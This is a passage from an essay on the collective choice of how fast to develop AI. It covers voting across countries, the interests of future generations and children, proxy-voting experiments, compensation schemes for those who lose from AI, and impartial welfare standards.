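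A more revealing test would be to ask each government whether it would accept a joint pause if inspections were perfect and free. If both said yes, they would share an interest in a pause, as in the first table. If only one said yes, it could be in A's position in the second table. The other would resemble B unless it thought AI was safe. But governments might not answer honestly, since appearing reluctant could help them get better terms.

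### Who should vote?

A country's vote on slowing AI may correctly identify what is in the interest of most of its people and still be wrong for most people in the world. In an invented example, the world has four countries, and everyone knows their own interest and votes for it.

| Country | Population | People who gain from slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI leader | 100 million | 60 million |
| Large country without AI companies | 500 million | 150 million |
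| First small state | 50 million | 40 million |
| Second small state | 50 million | 40 million |

Even if voting procedures work perfectly, they can give different results on slowing AI because they measure different majorities. In a referendum in the leading country, 60% of voters would approve slowing AI. In a world referendum, voters would reject it, because only 290 million of the 700 million people would gain. If each country had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, and voted for the interest of most of its people, slowing would win three to one.

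The jury theorem can't be used to determine which of them is right. One natural principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. By this principle, everyone in the world should have a say in a decision that could cause or prevent human extinction. If a pause in one country delayed new medicines in others, people in those countries should have a say in the pause too. A tax on replacing American office workers with AI would mostly affect Americans, so deciding it by a national vote would be easier to defend.

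In practice, a few governments and companies may decide for everyone else. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI in July had never before taken part in any discussion of the subject. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. She also agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to a foreign company's AI models in an emergency. That would let Barbados protect itself from some misuse and cyberattacks, but it would do little against a superintelligence that escaped control elsewhere.

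Scher and colleagues defend a small council by arguing that it can respond quickly and that the United States and China are essential to any agreement. Those are good reasons to let the two countries negotiate inspection details, where speed and technical knowledge matter, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much growth other countries should give up or how much risk those countries should bear.

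Who gets to vote matters less when the danger is greater. If a pause would prevent a likely catastrophe, it could benefit most people in all four countries, and each of the three procedures would approve it. Well-informed American voters could then make the right decision for Nigerians without consulting them. If the danger is small and a pause would mainly affect jobs, profits and access to medicine, American votes are poor evidence of what is good for Nigerians.

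## Which pace would serve future generations, and who can speak for them?

If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, people who do not yet exist should have a say in the pace of AI. They and their descendants may live with the results for far longer than anyone now alive, but they cannot vote, strike or refuse to sign a treaty. The choice may also determine whether they exist, because if AI causes human extinction, there will be no later generations and nobody left to object.

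### One percentage point against ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) takes the impersonal view, which counts the good of all possible future people, including those whose existence depends on the choice. His opening argument appears to favor speed. An advanced civilization could settle other stars, so every moment of delay wastes energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. Bostrom assumes that our supercluster of galaxies has 10^13 stars and that each could support ten billion people, or 10^23 people in total. If each person lived for a century, or about three billion seconds, one second of delay would lose about 30 trillion lives, consistent with Bostrom's figure of over ten trillion.

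He nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would prevent only the earliest. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Bostrom bases this figure on the fact that galaxies last for billions of years, and a short calculation reproduces it. Let T be the number of years for which a civilization could use these resources, and p the probability that it survives to do so. If every year is equally valuable, the expected value without a delay is pT. A delay of d years that raises the probability of survival by Δ changes this to (p + Δ)(T − d). The two are equal when

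d = ΔT/(p + Δ).

If T is one billion years and Δ is 0.01, d is at least 10 million years, because p + Δ cannot exceed 1. If the delay raises the probability of survival from 80% to 81%, d is about 12 million years.

On this view, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only one part in 100 million. The 25-year-old and the 80-year-old disagreed about a ten-year delay, but their stakes would be too small to affect the answer. The argument favors delay only if delay makes AI safer. If a pause drove research into secret programs and raised the risk slightly, the same reasoning would count heavily against the pause.

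### Discounting and later dangers

The calculation gives a life a million years from now the same weight as a life today. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At a discount rate of r, the longest worthwhile delay becomes

d = ln((p + Δ)/p)/r.

A constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect if it continues during and after the delay, because humanity is less likely to survive to enjoy a later benefit. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting to raise the probability of surviving AI from 80% to 81%. Like Bostrom's argument, the table includes only the value of what comes after the delay.

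| Assumption | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| One billion equally valuable years | 12 million years |
| Other extinction risks of 0.01% a year | 124 years |
| Other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 12 years |
| Discount rate of 1% a year | 15 months |
| Discount rate of 5% a year | 3 months |

Discounting removes the case for extremely long delays but can leave a case for shorter ones. If a delay cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, it would be worth waiting almost 12 years at a discount rate of 1%, and a little over two years at 5%.

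The philosopher Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, rejects such discounting. He points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He compares distance in time to distance in space. Someone who carelessly shoots an arrow into a wood is to blame if it hits a person, however far away that person is. Effects further in the future are usually harder to predict, but Parfit thinks predictability tracks distance in time too roughly to justify a fixed yearly rate.

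Even people who care about the future as much as the present can object that surviving AI would secure much less than Bostrom assumes, because later dangers would remain. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last only another 1,000 years on average. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the yearly risk may be far lower, and cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks 0.1% is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, humanity's expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years would by itself add 10 million years to that expectation. A small chance of a very long future would restore much of Bostrom's argument, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate that chance.

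It is also uncertain whether delay would leave future people worse off. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) shows that this depends on what eventually ends humanity. If an asteroid ends it on a fixed date, delaying progress by a year means one year less at the highest level of development. But if progress itself leads to the end, delaying all progress by a year also postpones the end by a year, and humanity gains an extra year at today's standard of living. In the version published by Forethought, Ord compares faster progress in the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears less music.

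### Is anyone wronged by not being born?

Bostrom's argument treats the absence of future people as a loss, but many people think that a person who never exists cannot lose anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favor "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people," as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view. On this view, if nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, extinction is bad mainly because it takes about 40 years from each living person. He considers this a large disaster but compares it to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would not override every other goal. If some people now alive might live long enough, they have a much greater stake in humanity's survival but also a reason to want faster progress,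 since they could die waiting. Bostrom's 2026 model of the best launch date develops this second case.

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, tests the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. His example resembles some hopes for AI. Everyone discovers how to live for a thousand years, but the treatment prevents them from having children. They all choose it, and human history ends when they die. On the person-affecting view, this outcome is no worse than if they had refused the treatment. Parfit considers the view deeply mistaken, given what later generations could achieve, but he grants that it is not obviously so.

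### How the pace of AI changes who is born

Parfit's non-identity problem explains why the person-affecting view often fails to protect even the future people who will in fact exist. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month earlier or later, the child would have been someone else. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so the share of people who owe their existence to the policy grows with each generation. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thinks it plausible that after one or two centuries, a community would contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy was chosen.

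His main example is a community that uses up its resources, living slightly better for two centuries and leaving later people much worse off for many centuries. A decision about AI could have similar effects. Suppose that continuing at the present pace makes people richer for a hundred years but gradually leaves them with little control over how they live. Slowing AI would prevent that loss of control but reduce early growth somewhat. A woman born in 2300 after a decision to continue has a life worth living, though a much worse one than people would have had then if AI had slowed. She cannot say that slowing would have been better for her, because in that case she would never have existed.

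The definition of a common interest compares each person's benefit under slowing with that person's benefit under continuing. The woman in 2300 would not exist under slowing, so there is no benefit to compare in her case. Parfit thinks one can defensibly hold either that causing someone to exist can benefit them or that it cannot. If it cannot, she has no interest in either pace. If it can, she benefits from the decision to continue, as does everyone else around her who owes their existence to that decision and whose life is worth living.

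A poll of people in 2300 about which pace was better for them would not show which future was better. If continuing had caused extinction, there would be nobody to poll. Otherwise, different people would exist depending on whether AI development had continued or slowed, and if existence can be a benefit, each group would unanimously choose the pace that led to its own existence.

### What "the interest of future generations" means

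Most people still believe it would be wrong to leave the world of 2300 in a bad state. An example from Parfit helps explain what they may have in mind. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that causes death at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait because it would be better for "her child," which here means whichever child she has rather than one particular child.

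"The interest of future generations" has the same ambiguity. For people in the distant future, it can mean that whoever lives then would have better lives, but it usually cannot mean that a particular group would be better off if we chose differently. The first meaning expresses an impersonal value, which Parfit stated as a principle in 1984: if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one with the lower quality of life is worse. He later tried to explain such judgments with a broader kind of person-affecting principle, which also considers how good life would have been for people who never came to exist.

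People who accept that one future would be worse can disagree about how much that matters. Parfit holds that it matters as much as if particular people were worse off. Others give it less weight, which would favor the living in a conflict over AI's pace. The philosopher David Boonin agrees that such choices can make the world much worse but argues that a choice cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things much worse when an alternative would harm no one and have no other moral flaw. His answer does not settle whether to slow AI, because slowing it would harm some people now alive, such as the 80-year-old.

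The pace of AI could also change how many people ever live. Suppose one future contains 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 100, and another contains 10 trillion people, each with a well-being of 1. The second has ten times the total well-being, although its inhabitants' lives are barely worth living. Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that such a future is better. People who agree on all the facts and take the impersonal view could therefore still choose different paces, depending on whether they count total or average well-being.

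### Today's children

People who do not exist yet can still have ordinary interests. In another of Parfit's examples, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and it injures a child a hundred years later. The child would have existed anyway, so leaving the glass there harmed that child. Today's children already exist, and most babies now in the womb will be born whichever pace we choose. Unlike the woman in 2300, they can be better off under one pace than under the other.

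Children's interests can conflict with those of the old. A healthy five-year-old would gain about as much as the 25-year-old from the ten-year delay that harmed the 80-year-old. But a child with a fatal illness that only advanced AI could cure would have the same reason as the 80-year-old to want AI developed quickly.

When children can't vote, the option that benefits most people can lose. Suppose a country has 100 adults, of whom 45 gain from slowing AI and 55 from continuing. It also has 30 children, who all gain from slowing. Slowing benefits 75 of the 130 people, but if the adults vote in their own interest, slowing loses 55 to 45.

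### Extra votes for parents

The demographer Paul Demeny proposed letting parents vote on behalf of their children. With 30 extra votes in the example, slowing would win if parents cast more than 20 of them for it. If parents split the extra votes evenly, slowing would lose 70 to 60.

Governments have rarely given parents extra votes. Between the world wars, the French protectorates in Tunisia and Morocco gave a second vote to fathers of four or more children, according to *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (2020). The paper also cites a Japanese survey in which 68% of parents with children under the voting age approved of the idea, compared with 32% of parents whose children were older and 45% of adults without children. Parents may have approved because they care about their children, or because they would gain power.

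There is some evidence that giving parents an extra vote does not simply add their children's interests to the count. The paper describes an online experiment in which people voted on how much to donate to organizations that help future generations. When everyone had one vote, mothers of children under the voting age chose larger donations than other people. The difference disappeared when the mothers received an extra vote for their children. Perhaps they were already considering their children when they cast their own vote.

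Parents' votes also leave out people who are not yet born, and it is unclear how many votes they should have. If each of Bostrom's 10^23 possible people had one, whoever cast those votes would easily outvote everyone alive. The number of future people also depends on the decision itself. Any practical scheme would therefore have to let the living decide how much weight to give the unborn.

An official guardian avoids the problem of counting votes. Saijo (2025) notes in *Future design* that Wales has a Commissioner for Future Generations, whose job is to represent unborn citizens in policy decisions. The United Nations University has suggested that a planned UN envoy for future generations could encourage people in international talks to take part as "imaginary future persons." A guardian who gives advice can draw attention to effects that voters would otherwise ignore, but one with a veto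 over AI policy would need a much stronger claim to know what future people would want.

### An experiment with imaginary future generations

The idea of imaginary future persons comes from a Japanese research program called Future Design. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested it with students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three represented successive generations, although the instructions did not use the word "generation". Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money among its members.

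The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Taking A reduced both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, while taking B left them unchanged. Later groups faced the same kind of choice. Each group earned 900 yen more for itself by choosing A, but five groups that always chose A would earn 9,000 yen in total, compared with 13,500 yen if they always chose B.

In 35 of the 60 groups, one randomly chosen member had to negotiate on behalf of later groups. That member still received a share of the current group's money. The 35 groups chose the sustainable option, B, 60% of the time, compared with 28% for the other 25.

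The other members' opinions changed too. Just before the decision, 54% of them favored B, compared with 28% of participants in ordinary groups. However, 10 of the 33 representatives whose final opinion was clear favored A, the option that hurt the people they were supposed to represent.

The representative made the most difference in groups where at least one person had scored as less cooperative on a questionnaire. None of the nine such groups without a representative chose B, but 13 of the 21 with one did. Kamijo and colleagues caution that the students may have felt pressure to please the professors running the experiment. The students could also see later participants in the waiting room, whereas people today cannot see future generations.

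Later experiments used the same game but represented the future in different ways. The table combines the original result with results from *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* and Saijo.

| Change to the game | Sustainable choices without it | Sustainable choices with it |
|---|---|---|
| One member speaks for later groups (Japan) | 28% | 60% |
| One member speaks for later groups (Dhaka, Bangladesh) | About 30% | About 30% |
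| Everyone first chooses as if they were the next group (Dhaka) | About 30% | Over 80% |
| People's reasons are published for later groups (Nepal) | 64% | 85% |
| One member gets an extra vote for later groups (Japan) | 9% | 15% |
| Every member gets an extra vote for later groups (Japan) | 9% | 17% |

The last two experiments replaced discussion with a secret vote, and their results come from simulations based on how 144 students voted. The extra votes helped little because the students cast only about half of them for the sustainable option. Talking to someone who represents the future may therefore work better than giving that person more votes, although discussion did not help in Dhaka.

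### Whose judgment does a proxy add?

People vote differently when they vote as a proxy. In *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), two people chose whether to split money equally with a third, who represented a future generation, or to keep more for themselves. When one of them had a second vote to cast for the third person, about 70% of those second votes went to the equal split, compared with 31% of the same participants' own votes. People with only one vote chose the equal split 38% of the time when the experimenters explained the purpose of their partner's second vote, and 30% when they did not. Without an explanation, they may have resented their partner's greater power.

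These experiments mainly test whether people are willing to help later generations, because the best option for those generations is obvious from the payoffs. A well-meaning proxy voting on AI would still have to judge whether a slower pace would protect people in 2100 from a catastrophe or deprive them of medicine and wealth.

The participants who received less money in these games would also have existed whatever the others chose, so the games leave out the non-identity problem. A proxy for today's children can be right or wrong about what is good for them. Under Condorcet's theorem, if most of the children share an interest, many independent and competent proxies could find the correct option by majority vote. Proxies for people in 2300 could also pool their judgment, but most of those people have no interest in one pace over the other for a proxy to discover, so the proxies would first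 have to agree on what makes one future better than another.

Today's children will also be able to correct their proxies. A girl whose parents vote on her behalf in 2026 can tell them in 2046 that they chose the wrong pace for her. Someone born in 2300 could say that we made the world worse, but probably not that we should have chosen differently for their sake.

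## Can compensation give winners and losers a shared interest?

If the winners from faster AI development gain more than the losers lose, they can compensate the losers and still be better off. With enough compensation, everyone would prefer the faster pace. Economists have long made this argument in disputes over trade and machinery. For AI, its success depends on whether the winners actually pay and whether money can replace what the losers lose.

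### How a payment changes a vote

Suppose a faster pace gives 60 people 5 units each and takes 3 units each from 40 others. The winners gain 300 units in total and the losers lose 120. If each loser receives a payment of x and the winners fund the payments equally, each loser ends up with x − 3 and each winner with 5 − 40x/60. Nobody is worse off as long as x is between 3 and 7.5.

| Payment to each loser | Result for each winner | Result for each loser |
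|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −3 |
| 3 | +3 | 0 |
| 4.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 7.5 | 0 | +4.5 |

Without a payment, the faster pace wins the vote 60 to 40, and the 40 who oppose it are right that it harms them. Any payment strictly between 3 and 7.5 gives all 100 people a reason to vote for the faster pace.

The jury theorem requires more than this, because a common interest has to hold whatever the facts turn out to be. If AI disappoints and the winners gain only 1 unit each, the faster pace loses 60 units in total. If the winners had promised each loser a fixed payment of 4.8 units, each winner would end up 2.2 units worse off and each loser 1.8 units better off, so the conflict would remain with the sides reversed.

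An agreement to share the total equally avoids this. Everyone gains 1.8 units if AI succeeds and loses 0.6 if it disappoints, so all 100 people want to know whether the total will be positive. They could then pool what they know by voting.

### Could pay or do pay

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests for policies that help some people and harm others. Under Kaldor's test, a policy is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. His example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which made grain cheaper and landlords poorer. He thought that whether to actually compensate the landlords was a political question. Under Hicks's test, a policy is an improvement if the losers could not profitably pay the winners to give it up. In the example above they could not, since the winners would want at least 300 units and the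 losers would save only 120.

The two tests can disagree when a loss is large compared with the loser's wealth. Suppose an AI system would earn a company $100,000 and end a translator's career. She would want $200,000 to give up her career but could pay only $20,000 to keep it. The system fails Kaldor's test because the company's gain would not cover the $200,000 she would want. It passes Hicks's test because she could not pay the company the $100,000 it would lose by giving up the system.

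Neither test creates a common interest, because neither requires a payment. A policy that passes a test may increase the total, but a voter whose share is −3 still has a reason to vote against it. Hicks later argued that if a society used such a test for every decision, most people would probably come out ahead in the long run. That is plausible for a series of small decisions about roads and tariffs, but less so for a decision that could end someone's career or one that a society makes only once.

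### When can AI progress benefit everyone?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) ask when technological progress can be a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They start with an ideal world in which people can buy insurance against new technology before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. The winners would then pay the losers under a contract they had all wanted to sign. Real workers can't buy such insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something not yet invented, and partly because the premium is high once the danger is visible. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that compensation can make an economy more efficient by replacing insurance that the market fails to provide.

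Without that insurance, the result depends on the cost of redistribution. If redistribution costs nothing and the rest of the economy works well, a government can always make everyone better off. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that this will not necessarily happen, and that workers who are not compensated are rational to resist.

Losers usually receive less than winners give up, because taxes discourage work and investment and governments need staff to run programs. In the example, the winners can give up at most 300 units and the losers need 120, so compensation works only if at least 40% of what the winners give up reaches the losers. If the winners gained 2.5 units each instead of 5, at least 80% would have to reach them. When too little reaches the losers, no payment can make everyone better off, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect the losers to oppose the technology.

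In "Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment," Korinek and Stiglitz are fairly optimistic that AI's gains can be shared. In one of their models, machines replace workers completely, and in the long run the gains go to the owners of things that are in fixed supply, such as land. A government can tax land without reducing the amount of it, so it can compensate workers at little cost to the economy. Where direct transfers are impossible, it can compensate them by changing the length of patents and taxing capital, provided that the tax doesn't reduce the supply of capital much.

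Market failures can make compensation impossible even if transfers are free. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming in the early twentieth century. Better methods drove down crop prices, and farmers could not borrow enough to move to the cities. They bought fewer manufactured goods, so urban workers suffered too. When a technology leaves less to share overall in this way, the winners gain too little to compensate the losers fully.

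A strict Pareto improvement is also nearly impossible if every person counts separately, since each innovation ruins some competitor. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore apply the idea to broad groups, such as workers and entrepreneurs. This is reasonable for policy, but it means that even under a well-designed scheme, the correct option for some voters would differ from everyone else's.

### Did the losers from trade with China get paid?

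Korinek and Stiglitz compare trade to a new technology, because both can lower the demand for some workers while raising total output. The United States began testing compensation for losses from trade in 1962, when Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers who could show that trade had contributed to their job loss were eligible for retraining and extra income support.

Trade Adjustment Assistance did little when Chinese imports surged after 1990. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas with more and less exposure to those imports. In their 2013 estimates, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced annual household wage income by about $549 per working-age adult. Government benefits rose by only about $58 per resident, and 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. The two figures cover slightly different populations, but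 the gap is too large for that to matter. Most of the additional money came through medical, retirement and disability programs that Congress had designed for other purposes.

Compensation might have worked if the payments had been higher. Later economic modeling found that the country as a whole gained from the China shock, so the winners could have paid more. The economist Benjamin Hyman estimated in 2018 that workers accepted into Trade Adjustment Assistance earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose applications failed, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. The government's authority to accept new groups of workers into the program lapsed in July 2022.

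A compensation program for AI would have more trouble identifying losers than one for trade. A factory worker could point to imports of the product she had made, but a graduate whom nobody hires can rarely prove that AI is the reason. If the program required proof, it would miss many losers, but if it paid everyone, much of the money would go to winners.

### Proposals for sharing AI's gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that AI companies adopt a windfall clause before they know whether they will win. The clause is a binding promise to give away part of any profits that become enormous relative to the world economy. In their illustrative schedule, a company would give 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. With world output at $120 trillion, a company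 that earned $2 trillion in a year would give away about $171 billion, or roughly $20 for each person alive. The promise has a low expected cost while such profits are improbable, so companies should be more willing to make it early. No leading developer is known to have signed one.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a paper on April 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains that every citizen would have a stake in the fund, including those who own no shares. OpenAI's paper also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and taxes on companies' AI earnings, according to The Decoder. The company describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

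In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. OpenAI hoped other developers would do the same, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. By October the 5% stake was still only a reported idea. It would be worth about $125 per American at the $850 billion valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

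Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18 but not enacted, would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% of respondents supported moving half of the companies' stock to a public fund.

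Trump Accounts, which invest in the stock market for children, are the only one of these programs that already pays out. The government contributes $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. SpaceX and Elon Musk have promised two shares to every active account (Revell, *Trump Accounts explained*, 2026), and Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that a founder of Anthropic would also make a large gift (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026). The accounts held more than $9 billion by December 1, according to the White House (*Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*, 2026).

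In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Cannon (2026) proposes similar accounts for adults, invested in technology stocks. She estimates that $1,000 for every adult would cost about $270 billion, and suggests starting with a $5 billion pilot funded by philanthropists. One version would pay only people in industries where unemployment is at least 1.5 times its ten-year average. Workers would not have to prove that AI took their jobs, but this version could miss a graduate who has never worked in any industry.

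### Would these proposals remove the conflict?

A payment changes which pace of AI development is better for someone only if the payment depends on that pace. A child receives the government's $1,000 whether AI development speeds up or stops, so the deposit itself gives her parents no reason to prefer either. Shares can give their owners a reason to oppose a slowdown, because their value may fall if AI slows.

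If a pause cut the value of the shares held by Sanders's fund by 20%, the annual dividend would fall by about $200 per person. That loss might persuade someone with a small interest in slowing AI to prefer a faster pace, but it would not persuade an accountant who expects to lose $20,000 a year in pay.

Equal payments are also an expensive way to compensate a minority. In the example with 60 winners and 40 losers, paying 3 units to each loser costs 120 units, while paying 3 units to everyone costs 300, of which 180 goes back to the winners. If taxation wastes some of the money, equal payments can make everyone better off only if at least 62.5% of the revenue is left to pay out, compared with 40% for payments to losers alone.

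Public ownership creates another problem when the reason for slowing AI is safety. Axios notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. Sanders's bill tries to address this by giving the fund's voting shares to an independent commission that could block harmful decisions, but the commission would know that blocking a profitable model could reduce everyone's dividend. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation.

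### A claim based on risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a reason to share AI's benefits that applies even to people who never lose a job. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If companies elsewhere build superintelligence, she shares the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if it goes well. They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider arranging payment for people whom others endanger, especially when the victims could not be fully compensated afterward, for example because they would be dead.

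They also offer an argument from self-interest that resembles Korinek and Stiglitz's ideal insurance. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would prefer a guaranteed modest share to a small chance of a fortune, so they should all want to agree now to share. But a leading American company has a real chance of winning and the girl's village has none, so the company has less reason to agree than she does.

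Economic growth could make the cost of sharing very small. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5% of world output would give everyone $40,000 a year. A state could then care very little about foreigners and still make them rich. However, this depends on the growth happening and on whoever controls the wealth caring about foreigners at all.

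### Paying people before a catastrophe

Any compensation for a risk of extinction has to be paid in advance, because nobody would be alive to receive it afterward. People already accept dangerous work for higher wages, and Jones's estimate that an American should pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death gives a rough price. At that rate, a $1,000 dividend would compensate someone for a risk of one in 10,000. Dividing Sanders's whole $7 trillion fund among Americans would give each about $20,000, enough to compensate for a 0.2% risk. People may demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, and money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it.

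When a risk threatens everyone, payments between people redistribute the burden without reducing it. Suppose ten people would each need 10 units to accept a risk. If AI brings them 60 units in total, no division can satisfy them all, but if it brings 150, an equal division gives each person 15, and they all have reason to accept. Compensation can therefore create agreement to run a shared risk only if the total benefits are large enough to give everyone what they would need to accept it.

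Some of those benefits could be non-monetary. For example, a credible guarantee of life-extending treatment would give poor people more reason to accept an early launch of superintelligence.

### Will the winners keep their promise?

Suppose the 60 winners promise 4.8 units to each loser, the faster pace wins unanimously, and the electorate then votes on whether to pay. The winners already have their gains, and each would save 3.2 units by breaking the promise. If they vote in their own interest, they defeat the payment 60 to 40.

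The losers can foresee this. If they think the winners will pay with probability k, they should support the faster pace only when 4.8k > 3, or k > 62.5%. Even if the winners offered the full 7.5 units, k would have to exceed 40%. Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers may understandably doubt innovators who promise to share once they are rich enough but keep saying they are not rich enough yet.

OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that promises of compensation will last. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. Its reorganization in October 2025 removed the cap and replaced that promise with a stake of about 26% for the nonprofit, which may still prove valuable.

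Putting money or shares in a fund before the vote makes the promise more credible. Cannon cites Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue and pays nearly every resident an annual dividend. Even there, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Individual accounts are harder to cut, because a government would have to take back something people already own.

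Promises of compensation are even weaker across borders, partly because foreigners cannot vote out a government that stops paying them. Sanders's fund would pay only people in America, so a translator in Kenya who lost her clients to an American AI system would receive nothing. Spreading the same dividend over the whole world would give each person about $43 a year.

### Losses that money does not replace

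Korinek and Stiglitz point out that work can give people meaning as well as wages, so subsidizing jobs may be better than giving people money. A subsidy could let a skilled translator keep working, but she might feel differently about the job if she knew a machine could do it just as well. Status is even harder to restore, because not everyone can rank above average.

Money may still make up for these losses. People sometimes leave work they love for better pay, and a large enough payment might satisfy many of those who lose a career. But it is hard to find out how much each person needs. If officials ask, everyone has a reason to exaggerate, and if they pay an average amount, people who cared most about their work will remain worse off. People may also refuse a profitable offer because they consider it unfair, as they sometimes do in bargaining experiments. A payment of 3.1 units would leave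 each loser in the example slightly better off, but the losers might reject it because the winners would keep almost all of the gain.

### Paying those who lose by delay

People who gain from slowing AI can also compensate people who lose from it. Suppose a faster pace would give 60 people $100 each and cost 40 people $1,000 each. The 40 could together pay $200 to each of the 60 to accept a delay. Each of the 40 would then pay $300 instead of losing $1,000, so all 100 people would prefer the delay.

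An investor who loses $4,000 because of a pause could be satisfied with slightly more than $4,000. Paying AI companies is harder to justify. If a company's system endangers other people, Bostrom and colleagues' principle suggests that the company owes them money, but paying the company to stop would treat those people as owing it money. Either arrangement could make everyone prefer the same pace, but the company's owners would be richer if the company were paid to stop and poorer if it had to pay the people it endangers. Payments for stopping could also lead new companies to start dangerous projects in order to be paid.

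People who would lose access to better medicine may need help in another form. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a country where better AI would save 10,000 lives a year, ordinary health programs could save a life for $5,000. Richer countries that wanted a delay could then prevent as many deaths by giving those programs $50 million a year. The programs might not save the same people the new medicines would have, so some people would still have reason to object.

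An 80-year-old has the strongest reason to object, because money is little use to her if she dies during the delay. Better treatment for the diseases of old age would help her more, so young people who want the delay could pay for medical research that gives the old a better chance of living through it.

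## Can an impartial standard supply one correct answer?

If nobody compensates the losers, no pace of AI development will be best for every person, but one may still be best overall. A family choosing a town may find that none is best for every member, because the parents work in different places and the children want to stay near their friends. The family can still decide that one town is best overall if its members agree on how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

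An impartial standard supplies one correct answer for a community by counting everyone's interests under the same rule. The resulting option is correct by that standard, and the people who lose from it can accept this without pretending it is good for them.

### Five standards and one decision

Suppose a community of 100 people must decide whether to slow AI. The table shows how well each person's life would go, on a scale that allows comparisons between people.

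| Group | Number of people | Welfare without slowing | Welfare with slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 55 | 10 | 11 |
| Investors | 35 | 20 | 18 |
| Poor people | 10 | 2 | 3 |

Slowing helps 65 people and harms 35. The next table applies five standards to the decision. Its last column assumes a better-designed slowdown in which each investor loses 0.5 units instead of 2.

| Standard | Better option | Investors lose 2 | Investors lose 0.5 |
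|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Helps someone and harms nobody | No answer | No answer |
| Majority interest | Better for more than half of the people | Slow (65 to 35) | Slow (65 to 35) |
| Total welfare | Larger sum | Continue (1,270 to 1,265) | Slow (1,317.5 to 1,270) |
| Worst-off | Higher welfare for whoever has least | Slow (3 to 2) | Slow (3 to 2) |
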